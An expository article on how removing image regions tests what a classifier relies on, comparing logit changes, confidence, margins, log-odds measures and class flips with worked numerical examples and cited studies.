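# Logit changes and class flips as evidence of what an image classifier relies on

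## How removing part of an image tests a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog", "wolf" or "cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and nobody can work out their rules by reading the millions of numbers they learn. A network that labels dog photographs correctly may be relying on the dog or on the lawn and leash that often appear with it. To find out, researchers commonly cover part of the image, run the network again and compare the two outputs.

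The network computes a score for every class and uses those scores to choose a single label. Covering a dog's ears might lower the score for "dog" without changing the label. Researchers have reported both score changes and label changes as signs that a region matters, but the two are not equally strong evidence.

### From pixels to a decision

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strengths of red, green and blue. Each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets negative responses to zero. Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and found that its second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth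 to whole objects. The last layers combine these responses into one number per class.

That number is the class's logit, the raw score a classifier gives the class before turning its scores into probabilities. Some papers, including *Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024), use "logit" for the whole list of scores, but the word more commonly means the score for a single class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no unit.

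The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for image $x$, and the sum runs over every class. The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

For example, a classifier with three classes might give a photograph of a dog the logits dog 9.0, wolf 6.0 and cat 2.0. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which gives about 8,103, 403 and 7, and divides each by their sum, about 8,514. The resulting probabilities are about 0.952 for dog, 0.047 for wolf and 0.001 for cat. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so it labels the photograph "dog". Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the highest logit and the highest probability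 always belong to the same class.

Confidence is the softmax probability of the class predicted for the original image, here 0.952. The margin is the lead of that class over its nearest rival, measured in logits:

$$m(x) = z_{\hat{y}}(x) - \max_{j \neq \hat{y}} z_j(x)$$

The symbol $\hat{y}$ stands for the class the classifier predicts for the original image. For the dog photograph, the margin is 9.0 − 6.0 = 3.0, and this calculation does not include the cat logit.

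Both definitions keep using the originally predicted class after the image changes. If that class is dog, the margin is still the dog logit minus the highest other logit, so it is positive while dog leads and negative once another class overtakes it. Other papers define these measures differently. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compute the margin on the unaltered image, where it can never be negative. They measure the change in confidence by comparing the top probability before and after, even if it belongs to a different class. They point out that this measure can be almost zero when the prediction switches classes at equal confidence. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) uses the true class for the margin instead of the predicted one, so the margin starts out negative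 on any image the classifier gets wrong.

### Removing a region

Region removal replaces the pixels in a chosen part of an image with something meant to carry no information. For images, the practice goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who wanted to know whether their network was locating the object or using the surrounding context. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the output at every position, a technique now called occlusion. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The most probable class was "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when it hid the face and left the ball in view.

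In one photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the text on the car. But when a grey square moved over the image, the output changed most when the square covered the wheel, which was the correct label. A strong internal response to a region therefore does not establish that the output depends on that region, whereas removing the region tests this directly.

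The first step is to choose which region to remove. The simplest method is to slide a window across the image. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) moves a window of 5×5 pixels one pixel at a time and scores each pixel by the average drop in the correct class's probability over all the windows that contain it. Another method is to divide the image into segments beforehand. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) explain that researchers use segments because the information in an image generally lies in the relations among many pixels, so altering a single pixel rarely does much. They divide images with either a plain 7×7 grid or SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels close to each other in both colour and position. SLIC picks a number of centres, assigns every pixel to the nearest one, recomputes the centres and repeats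 until the centres stop moving.

Researchers can also use an attribution map to choose which region to remove. The map scores each pixel or region by its supposed importance to the prediction, and usually appears as a heat map over the photograph. Researchers then remove the highest-scoring area. Some methods compute the map from the network's internal gradients, without removing any part of the image.

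The next choice is the fill, which replaces the removed pixels. Common fills are black, grey, the average colour of the training images, a blurred copy of the region, colours extended from neighbouring pixels, and new content from a generative model. Solid colour is the most common, according to Pihlgren and Främling. Fills differ in how much of the original content they remove. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing* that a blurred region still depends on the original pixels, and that large smooth objects such as mountains survive blurring. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of very large images, deliberately keeps coarse content by filling each region with a low-detail version of itself, so that the test concerns only the fine detail.

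The researcher then runs the classifier on the altered image, the step that takes most of the computing time. Covering an image of side $L$ with separate square patches of side $w$ takes $1 + (L/w)^2$ runs, one for the intact image and one for each patch. A 224×224-pixel image with 32×32-pixel patches needs 50 runs, while removing one pixel at a time would need more than 50,000. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that pixel-by-pixel removal can take up to several hours per image.

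Removing one region at a time can also miss regions that matter only together, so some methods hide many regions at once. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, describes two of the best known. RISE passes thousands of randomly masked copies of the image through the classifier and scores each pixel by the outputs of the copies that left it visible. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs and uses it to estimate each segment's importance.

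The last step is the comparison. In its most common form it is a subtraction for one class:

$$\Delta_c = z_c(x) - z_c(x')$$

where $x'$ is the image with the region filled. A positive value means that the class's logit fell when the region went. Covert and colleagues analysed 26 explanation methods that work by removal and found that three choices determine each of them: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it sums up the results. On the second choice there is a strong habit. Methods for classifiers with many classes often follow a single output, the one for the class of interest. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, build the same habit into their notation, where the "prediction" that a method explains is the logit of one target class. The other logits come out of the same run, at no extra cost, and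 the subtraction leaves them out.

### Finding what matters and grading explanations

A researcher who wants to learn what a classifier relies on does not know the important regions in advance, so they remove parts across the whole image to produce an attribution map. Zeiler and Fergus used the grey square for this purpose.

Removal can also test an explanation method. The researcher takes a map the method has already produced, perhaps from gradients, and removes the regions it ranks highest to see whether the classifier's output worsens as expected. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) applies this test to microscope images of rock grains. The study took 30 correctly classified grains, five from each of six categories, and divided each image into segments. It ranked the segments by average attribution, removed them in 20 successive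 groups, and recorded the probability of the true class after each group. The score is the area above the resulting curve, so a map scores high if the probability drops sharply early on. The score can be negative, because removing a segment sometimes raises the probability above its starting value.

The order of removal determines what such a test shows about the map. According to a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, removing the most relevant features first tests whether the map found features necessary for the prediction, while removing the least relevant first tests whether the remaining features are enough to sustain it.

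Pihlgren and Främling used both orders to compare more than 300 versions of the removal procedure on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They greyed out each image in ten steps, once starting with the least influential pixels and once starting with the most influential. Their score is the difference between the two runs in the network's average output for the original class. Maps made by removing one segment at a time scored 13.3%, whichever of five formulas turned the outputs into a map. Maps made from thousands of random combinations of segments scored between 24.0% and 25.8%, with little difference between formulas. How a researcher divides the image and combines the segments can therefore matter more than the formula, although this ranking comes from a removal test that itself measures one class's output.

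### Evidence for a class and dependence of the decision

Whatever a researcher uses it for, the comparison can address two questions. One is how much evidence for a class the region held. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) designed the removal method in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* for this purpose. It marks the areas of an image that provide evidence for or against a given class, in ordinary photographs and in brain scans. A change in the class's score is a natural measure of this evidence, since a region may hold a little or a lot.

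The other question is whether the decision depended on the region. Researchers can test this by checking for a class flip, a change of label when the region is removed. In the dog example, a researcher who covers the snout can measure how far the dog logit has fallen from 9.0, or check whether dog is still ahead of wolf and cat. Zeiler and Fergus's two maps of the Pomeranian correspond to these two questions. The probability map shows where the evidence for "Pomeranian" lay, and the label map shows where covering the image changed the decision.

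Sharma trained a classifier to tell 70 families of aircraft apart and interprets logit changes and class flips separately in the same experiment. For every blurred patch, Sharma records the true class's logit and probability, the margin, the confidence and whether the predicted class changed. Sharma interprets a fall in the logit as reduced evidence for the correct class, and a higher rate of flips as blurring changing the final decision more often. Sharma also blurs randomly chosen patches of the same images, a control similar to the matched random region, which has the same area and fill as the tested region. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues separately report the share of images in a set that change class after removal (the class-change rate) and the share that keep their class with less certainty (the same-class confidence reduction).

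Such separate reporting is not the default. The standard ways to score a removal test listed in the DFKI catalogue include differences in the prediction, changes in loss and changes in accuracy. The catalogue lists the number of features that must be removed to change the prediction as an alternative formulation. Readers of this literature will therefore often see a fall in one class's score used to support a conclusion about what the classifier's decision relies on. How well does the fall support that conclusion, and which measurements would support it better?

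## Why a lower logit does not mean a different decision

Covering part of a photograph usually changes the logits of all the classes. When the dog logit falls, the label may change or stay the same, possibly with more confidence, depending on how the logits for other classes, such as wolf and cat, changed.

### The condition for a flip

Let $\delta_j = z_j(x') - z_j(x)$ be the change in the logit of class $j$ when a researcher removes a region. It is positive when the logit rises, so its sign is the reverse of the subtraction $\Delta_c$ above. Before the removal, the predicted class $\hat{y}$ leads class $j$ by $z_{\hat{y}}(x) - z_j(x)$. Class $j$ catches up if $z_j(x) + \delta_j \geq z_{\hat{y}}(x) + \delta_{\hat{y}}$, which rearranges to

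$$\delta_j - \delta_{\hat{y}} \;\geq\; z_{\hat{y}}(x) - z_j(x)$$

The left side is how much class $j$ gained on the predicted class, and the right side is the original gap between their logits. If ties count as flips, the decision flips exactly when at least one class meets this condition. If several classes meet it, the one with the highest new logit becomes the new prediction. In the dog photograph, with logits of 9.0 for dog, 6.0 for wolf and 2.0 for cat, wolf has to gain 3.0 on dog to flip the decision, and cat has to gain 7.0.

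A drop in the dog logit changes the label only if another class ends up with a higher logit. Suppose dog falls from 9.0 to 7.0 and wolf starts at 6.0. If wolf also falls by 2.0, dog still leads by 3.0. If wolf stays at 6.0, dog leads by 1.0, and if wolf rises to 8.0, the label becomes "wolf". Even if dog falls by 5.0, more than its original lead, the label stays the same if wolf falls by 3.0 and cat doesn't change.

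A researcher who infers from a lower dog logit that the decision changed is therefore assuming that the other logits stayed roughly the same. There is little reason to expect this, because the last layers compute every logit from the same internal responses, and covering a region of the image changes the inputs to all of them.

The exception is a two-class classifier with a single output, which assigns one class when the output is positive and the other when it is negative. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, point out that such an output is already a comparison between the two classes. The sign of the output after the removal therefore gives the decision.

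### Four removals from one photograph

Suppose a researcher takes the dog photograph and covers the sky, the background trees, the dog's ears and its collar, one at a time. The logits in this table are invented for illustration. Each change is the logit after covering the part minus the logit before.

| Region covered | New logits (dog, wolf, cat) | Change in dog logit | Change in confidence | Change in margin | Class flip |
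|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 7.0, 4.0, 0.0 | −2.0 | 0 (stays at 0.952) | 0 | No |
| Trees | 8.5, 4.5, 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.029 (to 0.981) | +1.0 | No |
| Ears | 7.5, 6.5, 2.0 | −1.5 | −0.223 (to 0.729) | −2.0 | No |
| Collar | 9.1, 9.5, 2.0 | +0.1 | −0.551 (to 0.401) | −3.4 | Yes, to wolf |

Covering the sky causes the largest fall in the dog logit but does not change the probabilities, because all three logits fall by 2.0. Covering the trees also lowers the dog logit, but it lowers the wolf logit three times as much, so the classifier gives "dog" a higher probability than with the whole picture. Covering the ears shrinks the dog logit's lead over wolf from 3.0 to 1.0, so the ears matter even though the label is still "dog".

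Covering the collar changes the label from dog to wolf, even though the dog logit rises by 0.1. The wolf logit was 3.0 below the dog logit, but it rises by 3.5 and ends 0.4 above it.

Ranking the four regions by the fall in the dog logit puts the sky first and the collar last, although the collar is the only region whose removal changed the decision. Ranking them by the fall in the margin puts the collar first, then the ears, the sky and the trees. The example shows only that these outcomes are possible. How often removing a region from a real image has an effect like removing the sky or the collar here depends on the network, the images and the fill.

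### Why softmax ignores a uniform shift

The probabilities stay the same when the sky goes because of a general property of softmax. Add any number $t$ to every logit, and the common factor $e^t$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + t}} = \frac{e^t\, e^{z_c}}{e^t \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_c$$

The margin does not change either, since subtracting one logit from another removes $t$. A single logit changes by the full amount.

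*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) applies this to attribution maps based on gradients, the rates at which an output changes as each input changes slightly. If an input moves every logit at the same rate $K$, it has no effect on any probability, but a map based on one logit gives it the score $K$, which can be large or small. Two training runs can also produce networks whose probabilities agree for all images close to a given one but whose logits change differently. The logit maps of those networks could then rank the same two inputs in opposite orders.

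Setpal and Liu extend the point to heat maps whose values add up to a class's logit. Adding the same arbitrary pattern to every class's map leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a map of one logit can highlight a region that has no bearing on the prediction. They propose subtracting one class's map from another's, which cancels the shared pattern. They prove that the full set of these differences for a class determines its probability, whereas the original map determines only its logit.

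Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, found signs that uniform logit shifts happen in real networks. They trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's logits alone, then added a constant to all the logits and looked at how the reconstruction changed. For a classifier trained to withstand adversarial images (pictures with small alterations designed to cause errors), the constant mainly affected contrast and sharpness. In the reverse experiment, they brightened or darkened real images and calculated the constant that best turned the new logits back into the old ones. In the same classifier, that constant rose steadily with brightness, while an ordinarily trained network showed a much weaker relationship. For sharpness, the relationship was positive in both networks but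 much larger in the first.

Softmax discards any shift that is equal across all logits, so training gives a network no incentive to link such shifts to an image's brightness or sharpness, but the link appears anyway. Filling a region with black darkens the image, and blurring a region softens it, so part of the resulting fall in a logit could be a uniform shift. Teterwak and colleagues altered whole images, so their results do not show how large the effect is when a researcher covers only one region.

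### What a flip implies about the margin

A flip does put a limit on how large the original margin can have been. Kalita and Singh prove that if an alteration flips the decision, then

$$m(x) \;\leq\; |\delta_{\hat{y}}| + \max_{j \neq \hat{y}} |\delta_j| \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. In words, the original margin was no larger than the change in the predicted class's logit plus the largest change in any other, ignoring signs.

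If class $j$ overtook the predicted class, then the original gap between their logits was at most $\delta_j - \delta_{\hat{y}}$. The margin is the gap to the class with the next-highest logit, so it cannot exceed the gap to $j$. Since $\delta_j - \delta_{\hat{y}}$ is at most $|\delta_j| + |\delta_{\hat{y}}|$, the first inequality follows. For the second, let $a = |\delta_j|$ and $b = |\delta_{\hat{y}}|$. Since $(a+b)^2 = 2(a^2 + b^2) - (a-b)^2$, the sum $a + b$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. This is at most $\sqrt{2}\lVert \delta \rVert_2$, because $a^2$ and $b^2$ are two of the terms in $\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2$.

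The dog photograph has a margin of 3.0. Covering the trees changes the dog logit by 0.5 and the wolf logit by 1.5. The total of 2.0 is less than the margin, so the inequality rules out a flip. The same is true for the ears, where the total is also 2.0. Covering the collar gives a total of 3.6, which is large enough to allow a flip, and the class does flip. Covering the sky gives a total of 4.0, but the class stays the same because the logits all move in the same direction. When the margin is large, a flip therefore requires large logit changes, but such changes don't always cause one.

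Kalita and Singh studied when flips add information beyond the classifier's confidence. They applied six mild alterations to whole images: a two-degree rotation, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. They then used AUROC to measure how well various scores separated correct predictions from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

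For convolutional networks with fixed features and a newly trained last layer, confidence on the unaltered image reached 0.876, compared with 0.819 for a score that combined flips with changes in confidence and 0.700 for flips alone. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, flips were almost useless, at 0.508, while the margin reached 0.773. The combined score was also worse than confidence in vision transformers (a newer type of network), in networks trained from start to finish on the target images, and in small ensembles. Computing it took seven runs of the classifier per image, compared with one for confidence.

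The inequality suggests why, since a flip depends on the original margin, which the unaltered image already gives, and on how far the alteration moves the logits. Flips can add something only if the logits move by different amounts for correct and incorrect predictions. Kalita and Singh checked this by comparing images with similar margins, and the size of the movement separated correct from incorrect predictions at only 0.515. Most of the images that flipped had started close to a flip.

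Flips helped when something had already distorted the network's confidence. On images with added noise, the combined score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. It also scored 0.83 at separating adversarial images from clean ones, against 0.37 for confidence, because the attacks make the network very confident in a wrong class. The gain on noisy images shrank to 0.002 when the researchers fitted a detector on other kinds of image damage and then tested it on noise.

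This study is about whether predictions are correct, not what they rely on, and none of its alterations removes a region. But the inequality holds for any alteration, so a class flip after a region is removed can occur because the removal changed the logits a lot or because the image had a small margin. A researcher needs the original margin to distinguish these cases.

The same inequality can identify images that are unlikely to flip. For each image in a separate set, Kalita and Singh computed the largest value of $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ across the six alterations. They chose a threshold that about 95% of these values fell below, then certified any new image whose margin exceeded it. Across 84 runs, this certified 23.2% of images on average, and in the worst run 0.3% of images were certified but flipped anyway. The share of images certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks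 on one set of small photographs to 63.5% for transformers on another. To certify images against region removal, a researcher would have to set the threshold using images with regions removed.

### Measures that include the rival classes

The margin drop is the margin before the removal minus the margin after it. The decision flips exactly when this drop reaches the original margin. In the example, the original margin is 3.0, so removing the collar, which causes a drop of 3.4, flips the decision, while removing the ears, which causes a drop of 2.0, does not.

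Some methods compare the predicted class with one rival chosen in advance. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the difference $z_a - z_b$ between a target class $a$ and a chosen alternative $b$, and scores each concept (a visual pattern extracted from the network's internal responses) by its contribution to that difference. A positive score means that the concept raises the target's logit relative to the alternative's. This helps explain why the network scored dog above wolf, but it can miss a flip to a third class. If a removal left the logits at dog 5.0, wolf 4.0 and cat 6.0, dog would still lead wolf by 1.0, but the label would now be "cat". The margin uses the highest rival logit after the removal, so here it would be −1.0.

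The log-odds change compares the class with all its rivals together. The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, $p_c / (1 - p_c)$. For the dog photograph they are about 20 to 1. Zintgraf and colleagues score a region by how much its removal lowers the logarithm of the odds, a quantity they call the weight of evidence:

$$\mathrm{WE}_c = \log_2 \frac{p_c(x)}{1 - p_c(x)} - \log_2 \frac{p_c(x')}{1 - p_c(x')}$$

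A result of 1 means that the removal halved the odds. The collar scores 4.9, the ears 2.9, the sky 0 and the trees −1.4. In terms of logits, the natural logarithm of the odds is

$$\ln \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \ln \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$$

so this measure also subtracts the rivals from the class, and a uniform shift cancels. One version of *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a heat-map method, uses the same expression apart from a constant. Another version subtracts the average of the rival logits. According to its analysis, the average suits cases where the rivals have similar scores, and the logarithmic form suits cases where one rival dominates.

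With more than two classes, the log-odds of a class do not always determine whether the decision has flipped. A class with a probability of 0.4 still wins if its two rivals have 0.3 each, although its odds are below even. A class always wins if its probability is above one half and always loses if it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

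In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020), Yi, Kim and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio $p_c(x)/p_c(x')$ instead. The choice of measure matters most when the classifier is nearly certain. If a removal lowers the probability from 0.999999 to 0.999, plain subtraction gives about 0.001, and the logarithm of the ratio is about as small. But the odds fall roughly a thousandfold, which gives a weight of evidence of about 10. Yi and colleagues also average their measure over all the classes, weighted by the original probabilities, to show how informative a region is without choosing a class first. They note that evidence for the top class is not necessarily evidence against the second. A region can support both, and covering it then lowers both logits and may not change the decision.

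Classes that look alike often share evidence in this way. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, builds a heat map by weighting the network's internal feature maps by their effect on one class's logit. For a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, it produces almost the same map for both species, centred on the blue body. Finer-CAM applies the same procedure to the target class's logit minus a fraction of a similar class's logit, which shifts the emphasis to the wings.

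To evaluate such maps, Zhang and colleagues cover the highest-scoring pixels and measure the relative confidence drop:

$$\mathrm{RD} = \big(p^c - p^c_{*}\big) - \big(p^d - p^d_{*}\big)$$

$c$ is the target class, $d$ is the most similar class, and the asterisk marks probabilities after masking. Rearranging the terms shows that RD is how much masking reduces the gap between the two probabilities. Class $d$ overtakes $c$ when RD exceeds the original gap. For dog and wolf, that gap is 0.904. RD is 0.444 for the ears and 1.102 for the collar, so only masking the collar reverses their order.

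On photographs of 525 bird species, Finer-CAM raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.192 when the researchers masked the top 5% of pixels, and from 0.245 to 0.260 when they masked the top 10%. A standard deletion test, which tracks only the target class's confidence as pixels are removed, barely distinguished the methods. The area under its curve was 0.079 for Grad-CAM and 0.076 for Finer-CAM (lower is better). On a second bird dataset, both methods had a deletion score of 0.024, but Finer-CAM raised the relative drop from 0.101 to 0.112.

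These gains are modest, and the comparison somewhat favours Finer-CAM, because the metric measures the differences between classes that the method is designed to find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second most probable class as the reference optimises the metric directly. That choice gave the highest relative drop, 0.198, while the fourth most probable class gave 0.174, the same as ordinary Grad-CAM. Still, the results show that comparing a class with a rival can reveal a difference between maps that measuring one class alone does not.

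### The case for logits

Researchers had good reasons for using single logits. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated pictures of what a network had learned about a class by adjusting the pixels to maximise that class's logit. They chose the logit over the probability because a class's probability can rise merely because other classes' logits fall. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less distinct.

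The argument is sound for their purpose. They wanted to see the class itself, and a picture that suppressed the other 999 classes would have shown them little about it. In a test of the decision, suppressing a rival matters because it is one of the ways a region can maintain the decision, as the collar does in the example. A measure that excludes this effect misses part of what the researcher is trying to find.

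Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps made from the scores before softmax with maps made from the probabilities after it. For a photograph of an elephant, the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three maps made before softmax looked much alike, because they highlighted the similar features that identify every kind of elephant. The maps made after softmax differed from one another, and they highlighted the ears, which decided between the three kinds.

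A drop in probability is also ambiguous. As Zintgraf and colleagues point out, it may mean less evidence for the class or more evidence for another. Individual logits can separate the two. Covering the ears and covering the collar both reduce confidence in "dog", but covering the ears lowers the dog logit by 1.5, while covering the collar raises the wolf logit by 3.5. This is a reason to record all the logits rather than only one.

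Probabilities also become insensitive when a classifier is almost certain. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that a network classified with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The gradients of the probability were so close to zero that Grad-CAM could not highlight the animal, but it could when it used the logit. The probability worked better for a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, because the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer and the probability map did not.

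Cai explains both results with one formula. If $E_c$ is the Grad-CAM map made from the logit of class $c$, the map made from its probability is

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(E_c - E_k)$$

The differences $E_c - E_k$ remove whatever the target class shares with its rivals, so the boxer disappears. The axolotl disappears because the weights $p_k$ approach zero as the network becomes certain. Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability, which keeps the map from fading, but a uniform shift still changes that sum because it contains a single logit. The margin is unaffected by a uniform shift and does not fade as the network becomes certain. For example, if the lead over the only serious rival falls from 30 to 20, the margin drops by 10 while confidence stays above 0.99999999.

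Lerma and Lucas also point out that the usual training objective for a correctly labelled image depends only on the probability of the right class. The gradient of that probability therefore captures an input's whole effect on the objective, whereas using logits requires the gradients of all of them. They generally recommend probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM whose gradients tend to vanish.

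Experiments have not settled whether logits or probabilities are better for attribution maps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the opposite of that recommendation. Methods in the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one did better with logits. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a path method and found the reverse. Switching from probabilities to logits lowered the method's evaluation score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.129 on average, but did not change the order of the competing methods.

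Much of this disagreement is about how gradients behave, but region removal does not need gradients. A researcher who has run the classifier on both images can compute any of these measures from the two lists of logits.

### Matching the measure to the question

The choice should follow from what the researcher wants to know. In this table, $K$ is the number of classes.

| Measure | Question it answers | When it settles whether the decision flipped |
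|---|---|---|
| Fall in the class's logit | How much of its raw score did the class lose? | Never on its own, except in a two-class classifier with a single output |
| Fall in confidence | How much probability moved from the class to its rivals? | No flip if the new confidence is above 1/2, and a flip if it is below 1/$K$ |
| Log-odds change | How much ground did the class lose to all its rivals together? | At the same two levels of confidence |
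| Relative confidence drop | How much ground did the class lose to one chosen rival? | That rival overtakes if the drop exceeds the original gap in probability |
| Margin drop | How much of its lead over the nearest rival did the class lose? | Always: the decision flips when the drop reaches the original margin |
| Class flip | Did the label change? | Always |

A claim that the decision depended on a region needs evidence of a margin drop or a class flip. The margin drop is more informative because a flip is only a yes-or-no result. Neither the ears nor the sky produced a flip, even though the ears accounted for two thirds of the dog class's lead and the sky for none of it.

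## Why many alterations lower a logit

The logit of the predicted class tends to fall under many kinds of alteration, for reasons that have little to do with which part of the image a researcher covers. If covering a dog's ears lowers the dog logit by 1.5, the drop is evidence about the ears only if covering another part of the photograph would have lowered the logit less.

### The tracked class starts at the top

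Researchers usually track the class that scored highest on the intact image. Some of that class's lead comes from what the photograph shows, such as a dog, but some may come from accidents such as the lighting or the exact crop. These accidents are more likely to have favoured the winning class than the others. If an alteration replaces them with new ones, those need not favour the same class, so its logit tends to drop. This is regression to the mean, which is also why the top scorer in one exam tends to do less well in the next.

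In the extreme case, logits are random. Suppose the logits of ten classes are independent draws from the same distribution. A researcher picks the class with the highest logit, then alters the image, which redraws that logit. The new value is higher than the old one only if it is the largest of all eleven draws, which has a probability of 1/11. The logit therefore falls about 91% of the time, even though the image contained no evidence for any class.

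More generally, let each logit be the sum of a durable part $s_j$ and an accidental part $e_j$ that averages zero and is independent across classes. If an alteration keeps a share $r$ of the accidental part and adds fresh noise that also averages zero, the expected change in the tracked logit is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\hat{y}}] = -(1 - r)\,\mathbb{E}[e_{\hat{y}}]$$

The expectation on the right is positive because $\hat{y}$ is the class that had the highest logit before the alteration. The selection effect disappears when $r = 1$, because the alteration then only adds noise, and symmetric noise lowers the logit about as often as it raises it. The effect therefore depends on the alteration erasing something that had raised the top class's logit. Region removal does erase content, but how much of a real network's top logit is accidental has to be measured.

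The margin has the same problem. Suppose dog leads at 9.0, wolf and fox are both at 6.0, and noise independently moves each logit up or down by 1.0 with equal probability. The dog logit stays at 9.0 on average. The higher of the two rivals ends at 7.0 three times out of four and at 5.0 otherwise, an average of 6.5. The average margin therefore falls from 3.0 to 2.5, because the margin uses whichever rival is higher after the noise.

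### Filled images are unfamiliar

A photograph with a grey rectangle in it differs from the photographs the network learned from. Research on out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike a network's training data, has found that such inputs often get lower top logits. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposed using the highest logit to detect them, with a low value marking an image as unfamiliar. Removal tests measure the same logit, so the grey fill itself may cause part of a fall.

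The last layer's arithmetic shows how this can happen. The network reduces an image to a list of internal responses, the feature vector $\phi(x)$, and computes each logit from it:

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$, $b_k$ is a constant called the bias, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the weight vector and the feature vector. If an alteration shortens the feature vector without changing its direction, every logit moves towards its bias. With biases of zero, halving the features of the dog photograph would change its logits from 9.0, 6.0 and 2.0 to 4.5, 3.0 and 1.0. The dog logit would fall by 4.5 and confidence would drop from 0.952 to about 0.80, but the label would stay the same because halving all the logits preserves their order.

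Real networks tend to produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a network on ordinary photographs with only two features, so that each image could be plotted as a point on a plane. Pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, clustered near the origin. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on increasingly rotated digits and increasingly noisy photographs, and found that the signal in the later layers weakened as the distortion grew. Training aligns each layer's weights with the features that training images produce. Unfamiliar images produce features that overlap less with those weights, so each layer passes on a weaker signal and the biases increasingly dominate the output. With the biases alone, a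 classifier would give every image the same prediction, roughly the class frequencies of the training data. Across eight datasets, the networks' outputs moved closer to this kind of constant prediction as the inputs became less familiar.

These experiments mostly used whole images of a different kind. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, ran a test closer to region removal. They blurred the main object in each photograph, left the background alone, and recorded how every feature responded. The effect on a class's logit depends on whether blurring weakens or strengthens the feature and on the sign of its weight:

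| Effect of blurring on the feature | Positive weight for the class | Negative weight for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Logit falls | Logit rises |
| Stronger | Logit rises | Logit falls |

An alteration can raise the logit, as two of the four combinations do. But the top-left combination dominates because training gives a class large positive weights on features that its objects activate. Dietterich and Guyer saw the same pattern in photographs of objects from classes that the network had not learned. For the photograph with the lowest top logit, the four types of feature together contributed 7.5 less than they did on average for familiar images, and the top-left type accounted for 6.2 of that difference.

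Dietterich and Guyer also checked whether the top logit could still separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones after they blurred the familiar ones. Blurring lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, which is close to chance, so the top logit barely separated blurred objects in known classes from objects the network had never learned.

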